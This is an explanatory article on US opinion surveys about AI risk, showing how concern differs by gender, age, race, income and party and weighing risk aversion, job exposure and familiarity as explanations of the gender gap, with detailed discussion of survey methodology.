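# Differences in attitudes to AI risk by gender, age, education, race and political party

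## How surveys measure differences between groups

In the United States, women express more worry about artificial intelligence (AI) than men, and Asian Americans express less than other racial groups. The worries include lost jobs, lost privacy, false information and harm to children. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, many of them by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation. Two large shifts have taken place since 2021. Adults under 30 went from the least worried age group to one of the most worried, and Democrats overtook Republicans in concern.

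*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. How far a group differs from these overall figures depends a good deal on which questions the pollster asked and who answered them.

### What the questions ask

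The June figures come from a Pew Research Center (2026) question with three possible answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question measures the balance of a person's feelings but not their strength. Someone with a mild worry and no enthusiasm picks the same answer as someone who expects a catastrophe.

Pollsters also ask people to forecast AI's effects. In February 2026 Pew asked 5,119 adults whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, and then asked about its impact on them personally. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that 40% expected a negative effect on society and 31% a negative effect on themselves. Men were almost evenly split about the effect on themselves (29% positive, 27% negative), but more of them expected a negative effect on society than a positive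 one.

Which age group appears most worried about AI depends on whether a survey asks about feelings or forecasts. People aged 65 and over were the most likely to feel more concerned than excited (59%, against 55% of adults under 30), but the least likely to forecast a negative effect on society (35%, against 48% of adults under 30, the most likely group). The two surveys were four months apart, but timing is a poor explanation because the oldest group was also the most likely to feel more concerned than excited in June 2025. A better explanation is that 21% of the oldest group answered "not sure" to the forecast question, against 8% of the youngest. The concerned-or-excited question has no "not sure" option, and a person can feel uneasy about AI without having a view on its effects by 2046.

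Small changes in wording also matter. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society, 31% chose the middle answer, "equally positive and negative". In *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), by the polling firm YouGov, 18% chose "neither positive nor negative". Pew's answer fits someone who expects both great benefits and great harms much better than YouGov's does. The samples also differ, so wording may explain only part of the gap.

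Some researchers ask directly about risk. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about each area separately and found that the age gap varied by area. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 67% of adults under 30 expected a negative impact on the environment, compared with 35% of those 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. On privacy and data security, the figures were 72% and 64%, a gap of 8 points.

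Group differences also change when surveys ask about the pace of AI development. When Pew asked whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 63% of adults chose "too quickly", with little difference between age groups (61% to 65%). About six in ten or more Asian, White and Hispanic adults chose it, compared with just over half of Black adults. Asian adults were the racial group least likely to expect AI to harm society, but people can expect good things from AI and still want them to arrive more slowly. Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Their answers reflect attitudes to China as well as to AI.

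Surveys also differ in how they ask about regulation. Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, and 68% answered "too little" in June and July 2026. Pew asked how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 67% had little or none. The similarity of these figures is a coincidence, since a person who distrusts government in general might have no confidence in its regulation and also want less of it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* asked people to agree or disagree that AI "requires regulation". This format probably overstates support, because people without an opinion tend to agree with whatever statement they read, which Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* calls acquiescence bias.

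### Who answers

Pew recruits its probability-based panel, a standing group of survey-takers, by mailing invitations to a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every adult has a chance of selection. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers who join through advertisements or websites that pay for completed surveys. Pollsters weight the results from both kinds of panel, counting the answers of under-represented people more heavily until the sample resembles the population.

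People who volunteer for a survey can differ from other people in what it measures. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) recruited participants through the website Prolific with a notice that mentioned generative AI, and says the notice may have drawn people who already knew the technology well.

False answers are a worse problem for comparisons between groups. Some volunteers click through a survey to collect the reward, and they tend to claim to be young or Hispanic. In a Pew Research Center test of February 2022, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. In 2023, Pew's Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau compared three opt-in samples with three probability-based panels, checking the answers against official statistics on matters such as benefits and military service. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports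 an average opt-in error of 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 2.6 points for those 65 and over. On the probability-based panels, the youngest group's error was under 4 points. Because the opt-in errors differ by age, they do not cancel out when one age group's percentage is subtracted from another's, so they distort the measured age gap.

Probability-based panels have their own weakness, because few of the people approached end up taking part. In Pew's February survey, 12% of the people approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those then invited agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the active members sampled took part, giving an overall response rate of 3%. Peter Enns and Joey Marshall think that so low a rate removes the method's claim to superiority, since the 3% who respond are unlikely to resemble the 97% who do not. In *Probability-Based Samples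 Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* (2026), they add that all 81 probability-based polls in one analysis of the 2020 election overestimated Joe Biden's vote, and that the opt-in samples in Pew's comparison all used crude quotas. Enns and Marshall work for Verasight, which sells both probability-based and opt-in surveys.

They have a point about national totals, which most of their evidence concerns, but opt-in panels are least reliable for subgroups. NORC (2025) accepts that opt-in surveys often come close to national benchmarks but finds them less stable for particular groups. NORC is a research organisation that runs a probability-based panel, so it has an interest in the matter. Still, probability-based panels deserve more trust for measuring gaps by age or Hispanic origin. The choice of panel can even affect the direction of a gap. In a YouGov survey for CBS News in May 2026, younger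 people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Pew's survey a month later, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, compared with 63% of those 65 and over. Differences in question wording may also have contributed.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Even an ideal random sample can give a result that differs from the true figure by chance. Pollsters express this as a margin of error, or "wiggle room" (Kennedy and Atske, 2026, *How precise are polls really?*). A margin of 3 points at the usual 95% confidence level means that if a pollster repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure. For a share *p* among *n* people, the margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The margin for the gap between two separate groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins.

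In the February survey, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly. With 2,664 women and 2,397 men, the margins of error are 1.8 and 2.0 points, and the margin on the ten-point gap is about 2.7. These margins assume that every interview counts equally, but weighting makes some count more than others. Uneven weights make results more variable, an increase that statisticians call the design effect, according to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*.

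Pew's published margins of error imply the size of the design effect. For an unweighted sample of 2,397 men and a share of 50%, the formula for a simple random sample gives a margin of 2.0 points, while Pew reports 2.3. The square of 2.3/2.0 is about 1.3, so weighting raises the variance by roughly 30%. For women, the design effect is about 1.2. With both design effects included, the margin on the gap between women and men is 3.0 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 7 and 13 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

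Estimates for small groups are less precise. Pew interviewed 554 Asian adults and reports a margin of error of 5.6 points for them. This implies a design effect of 1.8, so the interviews are about as informative as 300 equally weighted ones. Pew also interviewed only in English and Spanish, so its figures represent English-speaking Asian adults, and the margin of error does not account for people excluded by language.

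In the February survey, a gap between women and men or between the parties must exceed roughly 3 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The threshold is about 5 points for the youngest and oldest adults, and nearly 7 for Black and Hispanic adults. Annenberg's sample is smaller, with 213 adults under 30 and 289 aged 65 and over, which raises the threshold for those age groups to about 11 points, so the 8-point age gap on privacy could easily be due to chance.

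### Expected effect on society, by group

Gottfried and colleagues give the February answers on society for each group. The party figures include independents who lean towards a party.

| Group | Negative (%) | Positive (%) | Equally positive and negative (%) | Not sure (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 40 | 16 | 31 | 13 |
| Men | 36 | 22 | 30 | 12 |
| Women | 43 | 11 | 31 | 15 |
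| Ages 18–29 | 48 | 14 | 30 | 8 |
| Ages 30–49 | 39 | 17 | 32 | 12 |
| Ages 50–64 | 38 | 18 | 31 | 12 |
| Ages 65 and over | 35 | 15 | 29 | 21 |
| Lower income | 40 | 14 | 27 | 19 |
| Middle income | 42 | 16 | 31 | 11 |
| Upper income | 33 | 23 | 36 | 8 |
| White | 43 | 15 | 30 | 12 |
| Hispanic | 36 | 18 | 29 | 18 |
| Black | 35 | 15 | 32 | 18 |
| Asian (English speakers) | 24 | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Republicans | 37 | 19 | 32 | 12 |
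| Democrats | 43 | 14 | 30 | 13 |

Every group except Asian adults leans towards a negative effect. Asian adults lean positive by 6 points, which is within the margin of error for so small a sample. No group has a negative majority, not even adults under 30.

The largest gap in the negative column is 19 points, between White and Asian adults. The second largest is 13 points, between the youngest and oldest adults. Most of that gap separates adults under 30 from everyone else, as the three older groups are within 4 points of one another. Upper-income adults are 9 points below middle-income adults, while lower- and middle-income adults hardly differ. The gaps by gender (7 points) and party (6 points) are modest but larger than chance alone would be likely to produce.

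The ranking of gaps between groups depends on which answers are compared. Men were twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect, a gap of 11 points. Some pollsters report a net figure, the percentage of negative answers minus the percentage of positive ones. On that measure women score 32 and men 14, so the gender gap is 18 points and becomes larger than the gap between the youngest and oldest respondents, which is 14.

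### What "not sure" answers do to a comparison

Many pollsters drop people who have no opinion and recalculate the percentages. In the table, 40% of lower-income and 33% of upper-income adults expect a negative effect, but 19% of the lower-income group are not sure, compared with 8% of the upper-income group. Excluding those who are not sure raises the figures to 49% and 36% and widens the gap from 7 points to about 13. The same step shrinks the gap between the youngest and oldest adults from 13 points to 8. Both calculations are correct, but the first describes everyone and the second only people with an opinion, so a comparison between two surveys fails if they use different methods.

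Differences in how often people answer "don't know" are most persistent between men and women. The Argument's *What women "don't know"* found that women chose "I don't know" more often than men on all but eight of 98 poll questions, by less than 5 points on average. The political scientist Philip Cowley describes a larger British analysis in PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now*, in which women gave such answers at about twice the rate of men across more than 2,000 questions. Part of the gap arises because men are more willing to guess. In an experiment Cowley recounts, researchers asked knowledge questions that offered only false answers, and men were much more likely to pick one. Northeastern Global News (2026) also reports a study in which women were 6 to 7 points more likely than men to say they did not know what AI's benefits are. A low share of women expecting benefits is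 therefore partly due to more women answering "don't know."

### Raw gaps, adjusted gaps and composition effects

Every gap so far is a raw gap, the difference between two groups' percentages. A raw gap can be partly or entirely a composition effect, meaning that it arises because the groups contain different mixes of people. In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked people how worried they were that AI would cost them their job or some of their hours. 29% of adults under 30 were worried, compared with 8% of those 65 and over. But 73% of the older group were not working, against 13% of the younger group. Among people with jobs, about 33% of the younger group and about 31% of the older group were worried. Almost all of the 21-point gap is therefore a composition effect, although the 31% figure is based on only about 80 workers.

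Several characteristics usually matter at once, so researchers use regression. In its simplest form, this means fitting an equation such as *concern = a + b × woman + c × age + d × education* to everyone's answers. The number *b* is the adjusted gap, or how much more concern the equation predicts for a woman than for a man of the same age and education.

The table allows a rough check of this kind on Asian adults, 24% of whom expect a negative effect. Higher income alone does not seem to explain this low figure, since 33% of upper-income adults expect a negative effect. Nor does age alone, since the figure is at least 35% in every age group. Gottfried and colleagues confirm that the pattern for Asian adults persists when they account for gender, age, income and education together.

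Adjustment can also remove too much. If women worry more about AI because they more often hold jobs it threatens, holding occupation constant would remove a real part of the gap between women and men. The adjusted gap would measure only how much men and women in the same job differ.

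## How far women and men differ

Women and men differ more in whether they expect good from AI than in whether they expect harm. In February 2026, 17% of women and 29% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally over the next 20 years, while 33% of women and 27% of men expected a negative one, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Another 27% of each expected good and bad effects in equal measure, and 22% of women and 16% of men were not sure.

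The gender gap in expecting to benefit personally is larger than the party gap and smaller than the income gap. Gottfried and colleagues report that 25% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats expected to benefit, compared with 34% of upper-income and 17% of lower-income adults.

The gap between women and men is larger when polls ask directly about concern. In March 2026, 44% of women and 32% of men were "very concerned" about AI, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults reached by dialling random numbers. Men were about twice as likely as women to be unconcerned (25% against 12%). The poll's margin of error is 3.3 points. If half the sample were men, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap between women and men of more than about 7 points.

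The gap in that poll varied a good deal by topic:

- On health care, 53% of women expected AI to do more harm than good, while 51% of men expected more good than harm. No other topic put women and men on opposite sides.
- On daily life, 61% of women and 49% of men expected more harm than good. On education the figures were 69% and 59%.
- Among people with jobs, 39% of women and 23% of men were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.
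- There was no gap on working under an AI supervisor, which 81% of women and 80% of men would refuse to do.

Much of the difference between women and men is in how strong their concern is. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels in June 2026. In AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), 44% of women and 23% of men were "mostly concerned" about AI, while slightly more men than women were "somewhat concerned" (24% against 21%). More of the women than the men in this sample were Democrats (43% against 27%), and Democrats worry more. But if women and men of the same party had answered alike, the gap in those "mostly concerned" would have been only about 1 point instead of 21. Pew Research Center's *U.S. women more concerned than men about some AI developments* (2022), based on a November 2021 survey of 10,260 adults, also found that gender made a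 difference after accounting for party, education, and race and ethnicity.

### Concern and uncertainty

Women answer "not sure" more often than men, but this does not create the gap in concern. When Quinnipiac University asked people how concerned they were, it did not offer "don't know" as an answer, and only 2% of women and 2% of men volunteered it. The shares of women and men who were "very concerned" still differed by 12 points.

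The February survey included "not sure" as an option, and excluding the people who chose it widens the gap in negative personal forecasts from 6 points to about 10. Women were 6 points more likely than men to be unsure, but this cannot fully explain the gap in positive forecasts. Even if that extra 6% of women all expected to benefit, the share of women expecting a positive effect would rise only to 23%, compared with 29% of men.

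Uncertainty explains much more of the gap when the question calls for a technical judgement. In Pew Research Center's 2021 survey, 38% of men and 22% of women thought it possible to design AI programs that consistently make fair decisions in complex situations, while 35% of men and 46% of women were not sure. About 11 points of the 16-point gap therefore arise because women were more often unsure, and only about 5 because they more often thought it impossible.

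Women have also heard less about AI, which accounts for some of their uncertainty. In February 2026, 55% of men and 41% of women had heard or read a lot about it. Among all adults, 12% of those who had heard a lot were not sure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 24% of those who had heard a little. If women and men who had heard the same amount were equally unsure, the share answering "not sure" would be about 2 points higher among women than men, instead of the actual 6.

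### Use of chatbots

Women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots at all. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women said they had used one. By February 2026 the figures were 50% and 47%, which Pew Research Center treats as equal. In 2024 only people who had heard of chatbots answered the question, whereas in 2026 everyone did. This probably made little difference, because people who have never heard of chatbots are unlikely to report using one.

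Men still use chatbots more often than women. 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily, or about 54% of male chatbot users and 43% of female users. Men also use a wider range of chatbots. ChatGPT is equally popular with both (44%), but men are more likely to use Gemini (29% against 20%), Copilot (22% against 13%), Grok (11% against 4%) and Claude (9% against 4%).

Women and men use chatbots for similar purposes. Among people with jobs, 40% of men and 35% of women use them for work. Women are slightly more likely to use them for emotional support (11% against 8% of men). Nearly equal shares ask for medical advice (21% of men and 19% of women), even though their views on AI in health care differ widely. A person may be willing to ask a chatbot about a symptom and still fear a hospital relying on AI.

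Women report less benefit from chatbots and less confidence in using them. In all, 35% of men and 25% of women said chatbots helped their productivity, and 22% of men and 15% of women were extremely or very confident using them. These percentages include adults who don't use chatbots, but almost as many women as men use them, so the difference in the number of users cannot explain either gap.

### Catastrophic risk, slowing down and regulation

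In the February survey, women were 10 points more likely than men to think AI was advancing too quickly, and men were more likely to think the pace about right (23% against 14%). Women and men differed little in their support for regulation. In March, 75% of women and 72% of men told Quinnipiac University that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, a difference well within the margin of error. Party made a far bigger difference on the same question, with 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans giving that answer.

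In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll with the same title as the March one, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

In AIPI's June poll, 83% of women and 84% of men agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it. Similarly, 85% of women and 87% of men supported a guaranteed "off switch". These questions are poor at detecting a gender gap, however, because people tend to agree with statements put to them (acquiescence bias) and because agreement does not show how strongly they feel. In the same poll, the shares of women and men who chose "mostly concerned" on another question differed by 21 points.

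AIPI also asked people to choose between policies, or to say whether they supported or opposed a proposal after reading arguments for and against it. The last two columns of the table leave out people who were not sure.

| Position | Men (%) | Women (%) | Men not sure (%) | Women not sure (%) | Men with an opinion (%) | Women with an opinion (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban more powerful AI for now, rather than have no regulation | 58 | 68 | 16 | 22 | 69 | 87 |
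| Ban more powerful AI for now, rather than require safeguards | 21 | 21 | 9 | 17 | 23 | 25 |
| Make safety review compulsory, rather than voluntary | 65 | 64 | 9 | 18 | 71 | 79 |
| Support formal safety review before release | 69 | 61 | 10 | 20 | 77 | 77 |
| Support government safety testing | 64 | 55 | 14 | 22 | 74 | 71 |
| Support shared safety standards with other countries | 62 | 48 | 14 | 24 | 72 | 63 |

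Among all respondents, support for formal safety review is 8 points higher among men than women. But twice as many women as men were unsure, and the gap disappears among people with an opinion. Support for compulsory review is similar among women and men overall, but 8 points higher among women when unsure respondents are excluded. The sample is small enough that gaps of about 8 points could be due to chance, so no single result is strong evidence of a difference.

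Women were 10 percentage points more likely than men to choose a ban when the only alternative was no regulation, but 21% of each chose a ban when the alternative was compulsory safeguards. The 10-point gap therefore reflects men's greater willingness to leave AI unregulated (26% of men chose that option, against 10% of women) more than stronger support for bans among women.

International standards are an exception, since men remain more supportive of them than women even when respondents who are unsure are excluded. The question included a warning that such standards might give foreign governments influence over American companies and let China get ahead, so the answers may depend on views about foreign policy as well as AI.

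### Experts and teenagers

Men and women who work on AI also differ, and by many more percentage points than the general public. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, living in the United States, between August and October 2024. Among these experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women in the general public in August 2024. The gap was 27 points among experts and 10 among the public, but in both groups men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be positive.

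Male experts were also more likely than female experts to be more excited than concerned about AI (53% against 30%) and to expect it to benefit them personally (81% against 64%). These results describe only the experts who replied. Differences in where women and men work may also explain some of the gap, since experts at universities trusted AI companies less than experts at companies did, and the proportion of women may differ between the two.

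Pew Research Center notes that gender differences also appear among teenagers. Among adults, some of the sharpest contrasts are between groups that differ in both gender and age. In an NBC News poll of voters published in March 2026, net favourability towards AI (favourable minus unfavourable views) was minus 41 among women aged 18 to 49 and plus 2 among men over 50, as reported by The Greek Courier (2026). Because of the age difference, the 43-point gap cannot be attributed to gender alone.

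All these surveys cover only the United States, so they cannot show whether women elsewhere worry more than men, or whether the gap is as large in countries where people are more hopeful about AI.

### Change since 2021

There is little sign that the gap has widened. In November 2021, 22% of men and 13% of women felt more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, a gap of 9 points. In August 2024, men were 10 points more likely than women to expect AI to have a positive effect on the country, and in February 2026 they were 11 points more likely to expect a positive effect on society. The last two questions are similar enough to compare, but with samples of this size a 1-point change could easily be sampling error. The 2021 question is different, so it shows only that a gap of similar size already existed.

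Even an exact repeat of the 2021 question would be hard to interpret. According to McClain and Park, the share of all adults who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in June 2026. If men were still 1.7 times as likely as women to give that answer, the gap would now be about 5 points, and women and men would seem to have moved closer together.

Attitudes in 2021 also varied by topic. Men were more likely than women to think driverless cars were a good idea for society (37% versus 17%, a 20-point gap). Pew Research Center found that 43% of women and 27% of men would be very or somewhat concerned if AI programs could diagnose medical problems. That 16-point gap is close to the 17-point gap on harm in health care in March 2026, although the questions were worded differently.

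The share of women using chatbots rose by 19 points between 2024 and February 2026, but the share who expect AI to benefit the country barely changed, going from 12% to 11%.

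## Caution, job exposure and familiarity as explanations of the gender gap

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why women worry more about AI than men. Women may be more averse to uncertain outcomes, they may hold jobs that AI is more likely to take over, or they may know and use AI less. All three could be partly true, but each implies a different prediction. If caution is the cause, women and men should agree when an outcome is certain. If jobs are the cause, the gap should be smaller among people who do similar work. If familiarity is the cause, the gap should shrink as women catch up in using AI.

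The cause of the gender gap is unlikely to be specific to the United States. According to the University of Oxford, a survey of ten advanced economies found a significant gender gap in attitudes to automation and AI at work.

### Caution

Risk aversion means preferring a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average payoff. It could explain a gender gap on many topics, because much about AI is uncertain. Even if two people agree on the chances that AI will improve or harm medical care, the more risk-averse person will worry more about it.

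*Risk and the Gender Gap in Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence*, by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, provides the most direct test. It began as a conference paper and was published in PNAS Nexus in January 2026. YouGov surveyed members of an opt-in panel in November 2023, according to Caltech's *New study examines gender differences in perceptions of artificial intelligence risk*. The 3,049 participants, who lived in the United States and Canada, rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities.

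*Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that women rated AI's risks relative to its benefits at 4.87 on average and men at 4.38. Both averages are slightly below the midpoint of 5, so neither group leaned towards thinking the risks were greater. The women's average is 11% higher than the men's. Northeastern Global News reported this as women being 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits, but average ratings don't measure how many people hold that view. The gap is about as large as the gender gap on international trade, which the researchers chose for comparison because earlier studies had found women more protectionist and had traced part of that difference to risk aversion.

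To measure risk aversion, the researchers asked people to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options pay $1,000 on average, so choosing the certain $1,000 shows a dislike of the uncertainty itself.

Economists usually explain such choices by the falling value of extra money. A second $1,000 improves most people's lives less than the first. Suppose the value of a sum to someone equals its square root. The certain $1,000 is then worth √1,000, or about 31.6, while the 50% chance of $2,000 is worth 0.5 × √2,000, or about 22.4. A certain $500 is also worth about 22.4, so this person would choose any certain sum above $500 over the gamble.

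At every level of education, more women than men chose a certain $1,000 over a gamble. Among people who chose the gamble, women and men rated AI's risks about the same. Women saw more risk than men only among people who took the certain money.

This result supports caution as an explanation, but it also shows that caution as measured here cannot explain the whole gap. If women saw more risk only because more of them are risk-averse, risk-averse women and risk-averse men would give the same ratings, and they did not. One possible reason is that a single choice is a crude measure. It puts someone who would give up the gamble for $300 in the same category as someone who would insist on $950. Women in that category may be more risk-averse than the men in it, but only a series of gambles with different certain sums could show whether they are. Magistro prefers the explanation that caution matters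 most when combined with a vulnerable job.

The researchers then registered their predictions and ran an experiment. Participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the probability that adopting it would create more jobs than it destroyed, from 100% to 30%. At 100%, women and men supported adoption about equally. As the probability fell, women's support fell more than men's, and at 30% it averaged 2.63 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for men.

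Women's support for government intervention also rose as the benefits of AI became less certain, Borwein and colleagues report. Men's support barely changed, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men*. This may help explain why polls find such small gender gaps on regulation in general, because a question that leaves the consequences of AI vague does not present the poor odds that women respond to.

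Magistro concluded that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment shows that the odds of job gains affect women's support more than men's, but it cannot isolate the effect of uncertainty, because cutting the probability of job gains from 100% to 30% also makes the expected result worse. By variance, the usual statistical measure of uncertainty, a 30% chance is exactly as uncertain as a 70% chance. A woman with no aversion to risk might still withdraw her support at 30% because she expected to be among those who lost their jobs. A cleaner test would hold the average result constant, as the money gamble does. It could, for instance, compare a certain gain of 100 jobs with an even chance of gaining 200 or none.

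Risk aversion also fits some survey answers better than others. It can explain why someone worries more about an uncertain technology, but not why they expect worse results from it. In the February 2026 survey, women and men differed more in whether they expected AI to benefit them than in whether they expected it to harm them. Many people may answer forecast questions by reporting how they feel about the prospect. If they do not, something other than risk aversion must explain women's lower expectations of benefit. The open-ended answers in the PNAS Nexus study fit this second possibility. Men more often named efficiency, productivity and medical or scientific innovation as AI's main benefits, while women more often doubted that AI had any benefits.

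The study is also limited by its date, November 2023, when ChatGPT was a year old and most adults had never used a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*, notes that attitudes may shift as people gain experience. The opt-in panel is less of a problem for the experiment than for the average ratings, because careless respondents are as likely to see one version of the scenario as another. They would make the effect of the odds harder to detect but would not create it.

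Most importantly, the study concerns money and jobs. The worst outcome is winning nothing in the gamble and a company with fewer employees in the scenario. Neither shows how women and men weigh a small chance of catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful AI system. Many people who refuse gambles over gains accept them when every option involves a loss, so a preference for a certain $1,000 poorly predicts how someone would respond to a threat to human survival.

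Women's greater caution may itself be partly a product of their circumstances, including their jobs. Morgenroth et al. (2022), in *The gendered consequences of risk taking at work*, ask whether women avoid risk as such or the worse consequences they face when they take it. Levy, Ru and Tymula (2024), in *The gender reference point gap*, focus on reference points, the outcomes that people treat as normal and against which they judge gains and losses. They suggest that the gap in risk attitudes would narrow if women and men had the same expectations, which transparent salaries might encourage.

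### Job exposure

Women's worry about AI may be a reasonable response to their job exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. According to eTrade for all, the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, finds that generative AI could affect about 29% of female-dominated occupations and 16% of male-dominated ones. It puts 16% of female-dominated occupations at high risk of automation, compared with 3% of male-dominated ones. Many women work as secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks, whose routine tasks AI can take over, while many men work in construction, manufacturing and manual trades, where AI can take over few tasks.

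According to People Matters, occupations with a substantial number of both women and men have an exposure rate of 28%, almost as high as that of occupations dominated by women. Exposure is therefore unusually low in male-dominated work and close to the norm in female-dominated work.

These percentages are shares of occupations, not of people. In high-income countries, 9.6% of women's jobs and 3.5% of men's are in the category most at risk of automation, according to ILO figures in United Nations University's *The AI Gender Trap*. In the United States, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for the Governance of AI examined which exposed workers would also struggle to find new work. The exposed jobs they identified are largely clerical and administrative, according to TechRepublic's *AI Threat Is Greater in Jobs With Higher Shares of Women* (2026). ZipRecruiter's *Record-High Women's Employment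 Meets the AI Stress Test* reports that about 6.1 million workers combine high exposure with a low ability to adapt, and that 86% of them are women.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, nevertheless finds that women and men are about equally exposed to AI overall. Its measure is highest for science and engineering professionals and chief executives. Most of them are men, and AI may make many of them more productive. The ILO's estimate differs because its high-risk category contains jobs whose tasks AI could do without the worker. Women therefore face a greater risk of being replaced, even though they are not much more exposed to AI in general.

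Exposure can also bring benefits. In *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI*, Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues (2025) found that a larger share of women than men work in exposed occupations in most of the six economies they studied. They conclude that women are both more likely to gain from AI and more vulnerable to disruption. Albanesi, Jimeno and colleagues (2025) found that across 16 European countries, the share of women rose in the more exposed occupations between 2011 and 2019. But that period ended before generative AI came into wide use, so the finding is weak evidence that women's jobs are safe now.

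The difference between men's and women's risk of being replaced by AI is too small to explain most of the gap in concern. By the ILO's figures, the share of workers in the highest-risk jobs is 6.1 points higher among women than among men. If people in these jobs were 30 points more likely than everyone else to be "very concerned" about AI, the difference in jobs would add about 1.8 points (6.1% × 30) to the gender gap, which was 12 points in Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll. Job exposure could explain more of the gap under a broader definition, but that definition would also include many people whom AI is likely to help.

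Borwein and colleagues' results also count against job exposure as the main cause. They measured exposure mainly by education, reasoning that people with degrees can adapt more easily. But Hedrih notes that women are rapidly overtaking men in higher education, so by education alone women should be less worried than men. Borwein and colleagues' argument depends instead on people without degrees, among whom women hold more exposed jobs than men. They checked this with separate measures for each occupation.

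People with less education saw more risk in AI. But women saw more risk than men with the same level of education, whether AI was likely to assist them in their jobs or automate the work, as Fortune (2026) reports. Among risk-averse people, men's ratings depended somewhat more on their own exposure than women's did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if exposure were the main source of women's concern.

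Comparisons within a single field provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Exploring perceived AI substitution in future accounting frameworks*, women averaged 3.47 and men 3.22 on a five-point scale of anxiety about AI, even though both groups trusted the technology about equally and considered themselves about equally adaptable. But jobs within accounting vary, and if women do more of the routine bookkeeping, job exposure could still explain the difference.

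Evidence is mixed on whether women are more anxious than men about losing their jobs to AI. American women are more likely than American men to worry that AI will make their own job obsolete. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) surveyed 1,151 adults and found that men scored slightly higher than women on fear of being replaced, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. The researchers, who work at a Turkish university, recruited people through mailing lists, social media and public institutions, so their sample may not represent any country's population.

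Job exposure is especially weak at explaining the gap on health care, the topic on which American women and men disagree most. Exposure to AI's harms in general explains it better. The Brighter Side of News cites earlier research in which biased algorithms disadvantaged women in health care, hiring and lending. Ulea (2026), in *Women are more sceptical of AI than men*, adds sexually explicit deepfakes (fabricated images or videos of real people) to these harms. The National Partnership for Women & Families, an advocacy group, argues that women's caution is often well founded, and describes an experiment in which ChatGPT wrote CVs that portrayed women as younger. This evidence doesn't show how many women think of such harms when they answer polls.

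### Familiarity

People often fear a technology less once they have used it and learned what it can and can't do. According to Fortune, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, found that women know less than men about how to use AI tools and give up on them sooner. If so, some of women's concern about AI could come from having had less practice with it.

A small study of AI anxiety gives the familiarity explanation its best support. Russo, Romano and colleagues surveyed 335 adults online for *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (2025). On a seven-point scale of anxiety about AI, women averaged 4.00 and men 3.52. Women also rated their own knowledge of AI lower (2.99 against 4.17, also out of 7) and reported using it less (3.21 against 4.37). Gender accounted for about 4% of the variation in anxiety but 13% of the variation in self-rated knowledge,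 so women and men differed much more in how well they thought they understood AI than in how anxious it made them.

Russo and colleagues did not report how much of the anxiety gap remains between women and men with equal use and knowledge of AI, but the correlations they published are enough to estimate it. In a regression that controls for use and self-rated knowledge, the gap falls from 0.48 points to about 0.13, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. Familiarity could therefore account for nearly three-quarters of the gap in this sample.

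That estimate is probably too high, because anxiety may lead people to avoid AI and so learn less about it. People's ratings of their own knowledge may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. The study used a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to recruit. Of the participants, 98% were Italian and almost half did not work, and their average age was 30.

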